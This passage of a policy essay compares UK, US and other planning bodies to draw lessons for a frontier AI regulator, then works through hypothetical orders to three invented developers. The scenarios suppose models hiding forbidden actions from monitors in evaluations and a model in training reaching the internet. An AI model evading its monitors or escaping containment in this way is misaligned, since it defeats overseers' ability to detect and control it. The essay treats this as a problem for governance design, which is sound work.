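The Authority had about six months to agree terms for Cavendish Fluor's last two years. It now repaid the company's costs and offered a fee of up to £152 million for the whole five years, including about £20 million for leaving early. This was as much as it had expected the company to earn over 14 years if costs overran. But the Authority was in a weak position, and the National Audit Office judged in *The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority* (2020) that it had done well to avoid another lawsuit and keep the work going. Cavendish Fluor completed 93% of the work by value and received £143 million.

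The new terms included two sets of 97 targets that show how much the design of a fee can matter:

| Type of target | Fee available | Average per target | Fully achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestones along the way, such as draining a pond | £113.5 million | £1.17 million | 91 of 97 |
| Condition of the sites at the end | £4.5 million | £46,000 | 45 of 97 |

The contractor met twice as many of the well-paid targets. Money may not fully explain the difference, because Cavendish Fluor complained that the Authority had designed the second set in a hurry and without enough evidence. Even so, the Authority offered very little for the results its strategy was meant to produce.

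On 1 September 2019 the site company, Magnox Ltd, became a subsidiary of the Authority. The Authority had decided in 2015 to take back Sellafield, its largest and most dangerous site, and it later announced the same plan for Dounreay and the national low-level waste store. It expected to know its sites better under direct control. Ownership should also make it easier to change the work, because the Authority does not have to hold a new competition when a subsidiary finds, for example, more asbestos.

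There are also arguments against replacing the contractor with a subsidiary. The Authority believed that Cavendish Fluor had saved about £255 million by 2017 compared with the old contracts, although nobody had audited the figure, and a subsidiary with no competitors may be under less pressure to save. Nor does ownership guarantee knowledge of the sites. The Authority had owned them all along, yet in July 2019 its estimate of the cost of getting the Magnox sites ready to seal still ranged from £6.9 billion to £8.7 billion. The National Audit Office thought it was too early to say whether the new arrangement would work better.

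### A separate judge of safety

A separate body, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, licenses the site companies and decides whether the Authority's sites are safe. Under the 2004 act, a direction from the Authority cannot authorise a company to break its other legal obligations. If the Authority wanted a pond drained by March and the regulator found the pumps unsafe, the company would have to leave the pond full, and the Authority would miss a target in its annual plan.

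This separation can delay the work, but it keeps the safety decision away from people who are worried about a budget. Dublin's docklands authority had no such separation when it certified a building under an agreement that would bring it land. The separation also helped during the Magnox dispute, because the Authority's legal troubles gave the nuclear regulator no reason to relax its standards. By the end of the contract, the regulator considered the reduction in hazard at the sites significant, even though the contract had failed commercially.

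### The electricity planner

NESO's job is much harder in one respect, because it owns almost none of the system it plans. The *Energy Act 2023* created the role of "Independent System Operator and Planner" and lets the Energy Secretary give that role to one company, or take it away, by notice. The government gave the role to the part of National Grid that balanced electricity supply and demand. Ofgem's *Proposed form of Licensing Direction* (2024) shows how a ministerial direction would convert the company's existing licence when the company was designated.

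National Grid also owns the high-voltage network in England and Wales, so before the change the same group advised on which power lines the country needed and earned money from building many of them. Public ownership removed that conflict. It also brought the planner closer to ministers, so "independent" here mainly means independent of the energy companies. Ministers can fund the planner and, as the owner's representatives, influence who sits on its board.

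The act gives NESO three aims: meeting the government's climate targets, keeping supplies secure and running an efficient system. NESO must also consider the government's published energy priorities. If it concludes that one of the intended outcomes cannot realistically be achieved, it must tell the minister and explain why. This duty is useful because officials cannot easily keep quiet about a target they think is impossible. It would be more useful if the act also required them to publish the warning.

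### What NESO can order

NESO's most direct power is over the flow of electricity. Its control room can tell a power station to produce more or less within minutes, under rules that the station's owner has already accepted. NESO can also demand information from any company that works in energy or plans to. Ofgem, the energy regulator, enforces these demands against licensed companies, and NESO can take unlicensed ones to court.

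It has a less direct power over companies that want to connect to the grid. Connection offers used to follow the order of application, but they now depend on whether a project is ready to build and whether national plans need it, according to Regen's *Update on the Strategic Spatial Energy Plan* (2026). A wind farm with land and planning permission may have to wait if the plans call for wind power elsewhere. Few banks will lend to a wind farm that cannot sell its electricity, so the wait can stop a project even though nobody has ordered the developer to stop.

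Batteries show the limits of this approach. NESO can say how many the country needs, but it needs Ofgem's approval to change the rules on which projects get a place in the grid queue. Legal 500's *Energy Regulatory Update (UK)* (2026) reports that Britain had about 7 gigawatts of working batteries and another 83 gigawatts with a protected or confirmed place in the queue, but would need only about 29 gigawatts in total by 2035. On those figures, roughly three-quarters of the queued capacity is surplus. Many of the projects got their places through protections for developers who had applied under the old rules. In September Ofgem proposed to approve a fee that developers of oversupplied technologies would pay to show they were serious.

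NESO cannot order National Grid to build a power line. It says its network plan will "recommend the best options". Ofgem then decides what the network company's licence requires and how much the company can charge customers for the work, and ministers decide on planning permission for the largest projects. For Sea Link, an undersea cable between Suffolk and Kent, National Grid applied for permission in March 2025 and ministers granted it in autumn 2026. NS Energy's *UK government grants consent for 2GW Sea Link subsea project* (2026) reports that construction should start in early 2027 and finish by 2031.

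The 2023 act gave ministers a quicker way to change companies' licences while they set up the new system. For three years after the first designation, the Energy Secretary or Ofgem can make changes for purposes connected with the designation, after consulting the companies. The Energy Secretary can also direct Ofgem to make such a change, and so can override the regulator on this narrow subject until the power expires in 2027.

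### The plans in 2026

None of NESO's three main long-term plans is finished:

| Plan | What it covers | Who makes the main choice | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Spatial Energy Plan | Which energy sources Britain needs from 2030 to 2050, and where | Energy Secretary, from NESO's options | Autumn 2027 |
| Centralised Strategic Network Plan | The networks needed to connect them | NESO recommends | End of 2028 |
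| Eleven regional plans | Electricity, gas and hydrogen in Scotland, Wales and nine English regions | NESO, using a method that ministers and Ofgem approve | End of 2028 |

The British, Scottish and Welsh governments commissioned the spatial plan in October 2024. In late 2025 the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero recommended newer estimates of power station costs, according to its *SSEP timings letter to NESO* (2025). NESO then ran its models again, which delayed the plan by several months. The delay probably annoyed developers, but the Magnox contract shows what can happen when a planner goes ahead with old figures.

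By spring 2026 NESO had cut a long list of possible plans to six drafts, according to its *Strategic Spatial Energy Plan (SSEP) External Governance Quarterly Summary* (2026). It was due to send its options to the Energy Secretary that summer. New Power's *New generation cost data delays NESO spatial plans* notes that the dates of all three plans depend on the minister's choice. Ed Miliband was Energy Secretary in February 2026, and Miatta Fahnbulleh held the post by October. The regional plans are at an earlier stage. UKERC's *Regional Energy Planning is Back, for the First Time Since Privatisation* (2026) said in September that the full method would appear later in the year, before work on the plans began.

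The government already seems to want more than recommendations. In *Building an energy system that delivers for all*, Fahnbulleh told energy companies that even the best of them could not make up for too little coordination and long-term direction in the system. On 29 September her department announced Great British Grid, a publicly owned body that will invest in network projects and compete to build them. If a private company is slow to build a line that NESO recommends, Great British Grid may be able to build it instead, although it has no long-term budget yet.

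### Ownership, contract, licence and money

The two bodies get companies to follow a plan in four main ways:

| Source of power | Who uses it | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The Authority, over Magnox Ltd since 2019 | Can change the work and the managers | The public bears every extra cost |
| Contract | The Authority, over Cavendish Fluor | Can pay for specific results | Needs an accurate description of the work and is hard to change |
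| Licence | Ofgem, over the network companies | Binds private owners without buying them out | The planner has to persuade the regulator |
| Funding | Ministers, over the Authority; Ofgem, through the charges it allows | Can speed up or slow down the work | Weak against a company with other sources of money |

In 2014 the Authority owned the sites, controlled the money and had a contract with Cavendish Fluor, but the contract still failed. Inspectors with time to visit Bradwell might have corrected the description of the site, which more power over Cavendish Fluor would not have done. But the Authority had moved some of the staff who checked the previous contractor's work to help run the competition.

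NESO has the opposite problem. It can demand information from almost any energy company, but it depends on Ofgem and ministers to act on much of what it learns. This dependence protects companies from an overly powerful planner and lets Ofgem reject recommendations that would cost customers too much. It also lets a network company wait for three public bodies to agree before it has to build anything.

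Money is the least transferable of the four. The Authority could influence Cavendish Fluor through fees because the company had come to the sites to earn them, and network companies need Ofgem's permission to recover their costs from customers. A company that can raise billions from private investors and set its own prices has much less reason to follow a public plan to earn a fee. A licence would still bind it if it were illegal to operate without one.

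## What the cases show about designing an AI body

The table compares the ten arrangements. "Minister" includes a president, a governor and the European commissioners. The SAFE AI Act represents the bills in Congress because it comes closest to a shared plan.

| Body | Appointment and removal | Shared plan | Directions | Its power to override organisations | Minister's power to override it | Review | Ending |
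|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | President appoints and can dismiss | Voluntary accord with dates | None | None | Complete | Little for a court to review | President can disband it |
| European AI Office | Commission appoints; no protected term | Voluntary Code of Practice | Can make a developer fix or withdraw a model | Within the EU market | Commissioners already make the decisions | EU courts | None set |
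| SAFE AI Act (draft) | President appoints the Commerce Secretary with Senate consent and can dismiss at will | Federal standards and bounds on growth | Compliance or a halt | Can block a release | President can overrule the Secretary | Federal courts | Not yet law |
| Queensland's Coordinator-General | Ministers appoint; can remove for misbehaviour, incapacity or unfitness | Program of works | Mainly to public bodies | Can take over a permit decision | Minister must approve programs and step-ins | Courts, with less review of strategic projects | None set |
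| London Docklands corporation | Minister appointed the whole board | Informal frameworks | Seldom needed | Took over planning decisions | Control through appointments and grant | Courts and Parliament's auditors | Closed in 1998 |
| Dublin Docklands authority | Minister appointed; could remove with written reasons | Master plan and planning schemes | None | Certificates bypassed the council | Minister approved schemes but not certificates | Courts; full state audit only from 2010 | Abolished in 2016 |
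| Metropolitan Council | Governor appoints with Senate consent; can dismiss at will | Regional plan | Changes to local plans | Can block a local plan but not write one | None in the planning statute | Courts | None set |
| Canterbury recovery authority | Senior official appointed the chief executive | Recovery strategy and plans | Minister could direct councils | Minister could rewrite council plans | Minister made the main decisions himself | Courts, which twice ruled against ministers | Act expired after five years |
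| Nuclear Decommissioning Authority | Minister appoints the chair and other non-executives | Strategy and annual plan | To whoever controls a site | Can require changes to site plans | Minister approves strategy, annual plan and budget | Courts and auditors | None set |
| NESO | Ministers influence the board as owners | Three plans in progress | Power station output; information | Can change a station's output but not order a new line | Minister chooses the main option in the spatial plan | Ofgem | Minister can withdraw its role |

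Politicians choose the leaders of nearly all these bodies. Canterbury is the clearest exception, but the minister there kept the strongest planning powers. The power to dismiss a body's leaders can take the place of a formal override, as in Minnesota, so an AI act that limited only the override would protect the authority much less than it appeared to.

The cases give conflicting evidence about how much legal power a planner needs. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority had all four features of a single directing body, yet its largest contract failed because the authority did not know the state of its own sites. The much weaker Metropolitan Council still got Lake Elmo onto the regional sewer. Canterbury's authority was good at demolition and much worse at rebuilding, under the same act. These bodies seem to have done best when they could easily check whether a job was finished. It is easy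 to see whether a building is still standing, harder to measure the asbestos inside a reactor, and harder still to measure a model's tendency to deceive its monitors.

The cases also differ in how they involved the organisations that had to obey. London's corporation took over the boroughs' planning decisions and years later had to bargain with the boroughs. Dublin gave local people seats on a large council, but a smaller board bought the Glass Bottle site. On an AI authority, seats for developers or the public would likewise matter mainly on the panel that issued directions.

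The evidence is more consistent on conflicts of interest and time limits. The cases of Dublin's docklands and Britain's nuclear sites both support the rule that nobody should decide on an approval they would gain from. Canterbury's sunset clause was a firmer time limit than Queensland's declarations, which could be extended.

Judges and auditors write most about bodies that get into trouble, so this record probably exaggerates how often such bodies fail.

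### Where the comparison with councils breaks down

Lake Elmo could not move out of Minnesota, but an AI developer can copy a finished model to another country within hours and hire researchers there. Its data centres are harder to move. Belfield estimated in 2024 that by 2030 a frontier training run could need 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. On that forecast, governments would have to watch only five to ten companies, at sites that are very hard to hide. Belfield accepts that the argument would weaken if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made such facilities unnecessary.

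An AI body would face a wider information gap with the companies it directs than a regional planning body faces with local governments. The Metropolitan Council treats most of its region's sewage, so it knows at least as much about sewers as the suburbs do. In AI, the companies own the infrastructure. Nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is in private hands, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, according to Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*.

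Planning is also slow. A Minnesota city gets three years to update its plan, and a developer may replace its best model several times in that period. Canterbury, where some deadlines were a few days, is a better guide to the timetable an AI authority would need.

Developers are easier to direct than councils in two respects. First, overriding an elected council sets aside its voters' choice, while a company's managers answer to shareholders. Second, a developer can obey an order to wait by doing nothing. Most planners want something built, and an order cannot guarantee that, as the empty site at Hummock Hill shows.

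The authority would then have to check that no undeclared training runs were under way. Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with such a run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, which protects the company's secrets. Belfield also suggests letting only compliant developers build up large stocks of advanced chips. This resembles NESO's control of the grid queue, and it could work on a company that doesn't need public money.

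### Rights that companies have and councils lack

An American city has few constitutional rights against its own state. In *Hunter v. City of Pittsburgh* (1907), the Supreme Court let Pennsylvania merge the city of Allegheny into Pittsburgh even though most of Allegheny's voters objected. Cities can still enforce rights that a statute gives them, as Lake Elmo tried to do. A state could not merge two AI companies as easily as Pennsylvania merged the two cities.

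Companies can claim compensation if the government takes their property, but a planning case suggests that a short delay would not usually count as a taking. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a regional agency's freezes on building, which lasted 32 months in total, did not automatically entitle landowners to payment. Courts look at the cost to the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. A developer could argue that a 32-month delay costs far more in AI than in land development, since a model held back that long may be worthless.

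Trade secrets can count as property too, under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), so an authority that published a company's training methods might have to pay for them. Under *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a business can generally insist that a government inspector get a warrant, although courts make exceptions for some closely regulated industries. A developer could also claim that an order to publish information or withhold code violated its freedom of speech. Similarly, in British law a company can rely on the property right in the European Convention on Human Rights, but a council cannot.

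These rights would rarely stop a well-drafted direction, but they give a wealthy company several grounds for a lawsuit, and each ground takes time to litigate.

### A direction to three developers

Suppose Congress has created an AI authority under the Commerce Secretary. Its plan requires a developer to be able to catch a model evading its monitors before training a more capable one. Three invented companies have such training runs planned or under way. Alder intends to start on 1 April and Birch on 10 April. Cedar started on 1 March and expects to finish at the end of May.

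The act that creates an AI body has to cover training and unreleased models, and some current bills might not. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. The AI Kill Switch Act covers systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The AI Kill Switch Act might therefore not apply to the kind of incident that prompted it.

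On 2 March the authority's evaluators find that Alder's newest model hid a forbidden action from its monitor in 12 of 400 trials. By 9 March they have similar results from Birch and Cedar. Evaluators inside the companies can find such behavior quickly, but they are expensive, and their files would hold every developer's secrets. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect a body with that much access to become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

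The alternative is to rely on company filings alone. This would be much cheaper, but the company would decide what to notice and which changes are material enough to report, a risk the Magnox contract illustrates. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, instead combines government examiners with quarterly filings on how far AI has automated the company's research. A company would also have four business days to report a material change.

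On 12 March the authority drafts a direction. It could bar new runs until a fixed date, say 1 June, or until each company passes the monitoring test. A date is simple and treats everyone alike, but a company that fixes its monitor in a week would still have to wait until June. With a test, companies benefit from good safety work, but they would race to pass it and might train their models to do well on that test alone. I would use both, so that the ban ends for each company when it passes the test, or on a fixed date even if it hasn't passed.

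Cedar is harder to treat fairly. If the authority lets it continue, it will finish just as its rivals are allowed to begin. If it has to stop from 1 April to 31 May, its chips could sit idle for 61 days. At $2 an hour for each of 100,000 chips, that would cost $4.8 million a day, or about $293 million in total. The true loss would be smaller, because Cedar could use the chips to serve customers. A two-month delay is also not much longer than Anthropic's own postponement. According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), no incident had prompted that postponement, and the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

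The companies have until 22 March to object. In a joint hearing, Alder could challenge Birch's claim that its monitor is better, but each company would learn its rivals' timetables, the kind of information competition law discourages competitors from sharing. Separate hearings would protect the companies' secrets, but no company would know what the others had said. The European rules are a reasonable compromise because they let outside lawyers and experts see most of the file under confidentiality terms.

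A single head could decide on 23 March and would be easier to hold responsible. A board of five might need until the 25th, or longer if it were split. But the board would be harder for one company or one politician to win over, and its members could publish dissents that help a court see the weak points in a decision. When a decision costs three companies hundreds of millions of dollars, those advantages seem worth a two-day delay.

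The Commerce Secretary can now override the authority. If the act requires the Secretary's approval, the direction fails whenever the Secretary does nothing, and Cedar needs only to persuade one person to delay. If the Secretary instead has five days to issue a written veto, the direction takes effect unless the Secretary is willing to stop it openly. A bad direction could then take effect because the Secretary was busy, but a veto is still better for a safety measure, provided the Secretary has to publish the reasons.

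Cedar sues on 30 March. If the direction stays in force during the case, Cedar may win in August but recover none of its losses. If a lawsuit automatically suspends the direction, every developer will sue and the delay will never take effect. Congress could leave the direction in force and let a court award compensation if it later proves unlawful. That would protect Cedar, but the risk of having to pay $293 million might make the authority too timid to act.

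Publishing everything on the day of the decision would let outsiders check the evidence, but it would also show attackers which companies cannot monitor their models. The authority could instead publish the order and a short explanation at once, and the test results after the companies had fixed the fault. Officials could then keep embarrassing results secret long after the danger had passed, so the act should set a date for publishing them.

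The direction ends on 31 May. Letting the authority renew it alone would allow a quick response to new results, but a temporary delay may become permanent through repeated renewals. If renewal requires approval from a court or a vote in Congress, a justified delay may lapse before they act. Allowing the authority to renew once on its own, and requiring a court's approval after that, would limit both dangers.

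### An urgent order

This process takes about a month, so it would be useless if a model were already attacking outside computers. Suppose an evaluator discovers at night that a model in training at Alder has reached the internet.

| Hours after discovery | Action |
|---|---|
| 0 | Evaluator alerts the authority and Alder |
| 2 | Second evaluator confirms the connection from the logs |
| 4 | A senior official named in the act orders Alder to stop the run and cut the connection |
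| 5 | Authority tells Birch and Cedar to check for the same fault |
| 12 | Alder submits its objections; the Secretary can veto the order in writing |
| 24 | Authority publishes a notice of the order without technical details |
| 72 | Order lapses unless the government has asked a court to extend it |

The last step follows ARI's blueprint, under which an emergency order takes effect immediately. The order would stay in force while a court considered the extension on an expedited timetable, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. Anthropic's draft bill would require a judge's order before the halt. That protects better against a malicious official, but even a judge who was reached immediately would need an hour or two to understand the evidence.

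A mistaken halt to training can largely be undone, which favours acting first. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so Alder could resume close to where it stopped. For a company of Cedar's size, which uses $4.8 million of chip time a day, a mistaken 72-hour halt would waste at most $14.4 million. By contrast, the authorities in Canterbury could not undo a mistaken demolition. Halting a model that hospitals or banks already use would do more harm, so the official should need stronger evidence to do it.

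The authority must also decide whether to stop Birch and Cedar. If all three use the same faulty software, stopping only Alder leaves most of the danger in place. But if the authority stops all three on the evidence of one incident, a false alarm would halt three companies instead of one. The authority could instead check Birch and Cedar within a few hours and issue separate orders if needed, which is easier when their evaluators are already on site.

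### Political power and capture

A president could use the authority to punish companies. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. A president with that view could press the authority to delay a critic's training runs and let an ally's proceed.

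Presidents already have some of this power, as the June letters showed, and with fewer rules than a statute would impose. But the new authority could also stop training inside the United States, which export controls mostly cannot. Congress could reduce the danger by requiring every order to cover all developers above a threshold, so that a president could not punish an enemy without harming an ally. Officials might still choose a threshold that only one company met, so a court would have to look at the reasons for an order as well as its form.

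Capture by the companies is a more ordinary danger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and technical staff to handle complicated certification, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle with it. A high threshold would spare the small companies, but the large ones would still be the authority's main source of information and the most likely future employers of its staff.

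ARI proposes to protect the private verifiers it would eventually allow by routing developers' fees through a fund run by the regulator, rotating verifiers, and capping the share of a verifier's revenue that could come from one company. With so few developers, the cap cannot be very tight. If six developers paid a verifier equally, each would provide about 17% of its revenue, so the verifier could not meet a 10% cap. Rules on moving between jobs might do more, but they would also make it harder to hire people whom the companies can pay far better.

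### One mistake for everyone

A common plan can spread a common mistake. Suppose three developers build models with the same hidden danger, and each has an independent 10% chance of missing it. The chance that at least one misses it and releases its model is

$$1-(1-0.1)^3\approx 0.27$$

An authority with the same error rate would miss the danger 10% of the time, but all three companies would then release. Both arrangements produce an average of 0.3 dangerous releases. If one release is enough for a catastrophe, the authority is much safer, because the chance of at least one dangerous release is 10%, compared with 27% when the companies decide separately.

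False alarms do less harm when developers decide independently. If the models are safe and each judge wrongly rejects them 10% of the time, three independent developers will all hold back in only one case in a thousand, while a single authority will block everyone in one case in ten. A single decision therefore makes most sense for dangers that one company could impose on the whole world, such as a model that helps make a pathogen, and much less sense for ordinary product faults.

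The calculation assumes that developers make mistakes independently. But they use similar training methods and public tests, so their mistakes would often coincide. Separate decisions would then protect less against false alarms than calculated. An authority could recover some of that protection by having two teams test a model without seeing each other's results.

### Rivals abroad

In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive American systems. Claims Journal reported that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, blamed America for "tying itself in knots", including by pushing for government approval of models. A body's direction to wait could make the world more dangerous if it helped a less careful developer take the lead.

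Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with tighter controls abroad. The National reports that he wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely, and protect models from theft and from distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a rival's outputs. These measures could preserve the lead that makes it possible to wait without falling behind. But they have to work, and Associated Press reports that two congressional hearings that week concerned events that could have let powerful Nvidia chips reach China.

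If a foreign model passed a published score, I would let the authority reconsider the direction early rather than end it automatically. An automatic end would assure American companies that they would not have to wait while a rival overtook them. But it would in effect let the least careful developer in the world decide when the others could stop being careful, and that developer might exaggerate its results to frighten Washington.

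### An industry standards body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a body that would start with less power. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he models it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

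The body would use scores on regularly updated tests to decide which models counted as "frontier". At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The body could eventually coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers "if deemed necessary".

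The last provision would turn a standards body into something close to a single directing body. Hassabis does not say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, or what would happen to a company that refused. Private coordination would also raise the antitrust problem again, unless a statute or a supervising agency protected it. An AI standards body would probably also need a public agency to confirm its important orders. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because private bodies generally cannot exercise government power unsupervised.

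Nguyen and colleagues think a FINRA-style body could work if it is funded carefully. They would use no industry money to write the standards, but would let companies pay for shared testing equipment. Companies would have to promise both money and access to their models for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. Those promises would also be useful in a statutory authority, because a regulator that depends on a company's goodwill cannot easily rule against it.

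The administration has considered a similar plan. In July, Claims Journal carried a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator reporting to the SEC. In October, Daws (2026) wrote in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton might permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation. Clayton used to run the SEC, so he knows the model well.

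Two other company heads prefer different models. Axios reports that Amodei wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block releases from the day it opened, while Altman favoured an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies. Amodei's agency would be the easiest to combine with a shared plan. Altman's forum could do more about foreign rivals, but it could do little until other governments agreed.

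### Licensed private overseers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues against any central regulator, partly because government would adapt too slowly. Under this proposal, the government would instead authorise several competing private overseers. A developer that chose one and met its standards would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Ball would regulate the whole company, including its internal models and research practices, because individual models change too often to be a stable target.

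Competition among overseers would reveal which methods worked, and one overseer's mistake would not bind every developer. But a developer could stay out of the scheme. In the coordination game, legal protection would make a company wait only if overseers required waiting and the protection were worth more than 1, the gain from racing. An overseer that demanded a two-month delay would probably lose clients to one that did not.

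ARI's blueprint uses private overseers much more cautiously. At first, government examiners would do all the examining. In the second phase, a private verifier chosen by the developer would examine each type of risk alongside them. In the third, two private verifiers, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government, would do most of the examining. Only the government would judge whether the standards were adequate and issue penalties, and passing an examination would never protect a developer from lawsuits. Congress would have to renew the system after nine years.

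The second verifier is a good defence against a lenient one, because a large difference between their reports on the same model would prompt an investigation, but it means paying for two examinations. ARI accepts that a healthy market of verifiers may never develop, which is also a reason not to build an authority that depends on such a market. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raises a similar problem, that the severe-risk evaluations and audits in OpenAI's proposed federal framework rely on methods that do not yet exist. A single authority would have the same problem, though it could at least revise one method for everybody.

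### Several regulators

The United States already has the beginnings of an overlapping system. Tam's *United States* describes California's law, which has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, and New York's, which takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal reporting and whistleblowers.

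Several regulators are harder to capture than one, and a new president cannot dismiss California's. But if any of them can block a model, their false alarms add up just as the developers' missed dangers do. If three regulators each wrongly block a safe model 10% of the time, at least one of them would block it about 27% of the time. They could also give conflicting orders. One might require a company to keep a model running for an investigation while another orders the company to shut it down.

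Britain assigns nuclear clean-up and nuclear safety to separate bodies, which suggests a way to divide the work on AI without duplicating it. An AI planning body could set the common timetable while a separate safety regulator kept the power to stop a dangerous run. Each would need its own experts, who are scarce.

A single regulator could also control several points in the supply chain. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes making Britain's AI Security Institute a statutory regulator that would license developers, data centres and companies that build on licensed models. A board could order a developer to shut down a model. If the developer ignored the order, the regulator could turn to the data centre running it.

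The proposed thresholds are not well matched. A developer would need a licence for a run of more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but a data centre would need one at 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, a speed at which that run would take a little over three years. About a hundred of the Nvidia H100 chips introduced in 2022 could reach the data-centre threshold, so the rule would cover many university and business computers that could not realistically train a frontier model. A higher data-centre threshold would leave the regulator more time for the sites that could.

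### One joint project

Belfield's joint project would end the race among its members by having them train frontier models together. Participants would gain access to scarce advanced chips. The United States and its allies would first agree on and run a pilot with private companies, increasing the investment gradually if it worked. They would then bring in the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries.

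A joint project would control the only training run, so no one would need to direct three companies to delay theirs. But it would have no rivals' results to compare with its own. When three companies train separate models, a strange result at one can alert the others, whereas staff on a single project might not realize that their result was strange. The project would need an outside safety regulator at least as much as Britain's publicly owned nuclear sites do, because its managers would be judging their own work.

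The timetable is the largest practical difficulty. Belfield says that building such institutions may take years or decades, and estimates that frontier training could require a total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Companies that had already spent much of that money would want compensation for giving up their own projects. They would also have to keep developing models, or agree to stop, while governments negotiated. An authority that could set a common pace could therefore be useful even to people who think a joint project would be better in the long run.
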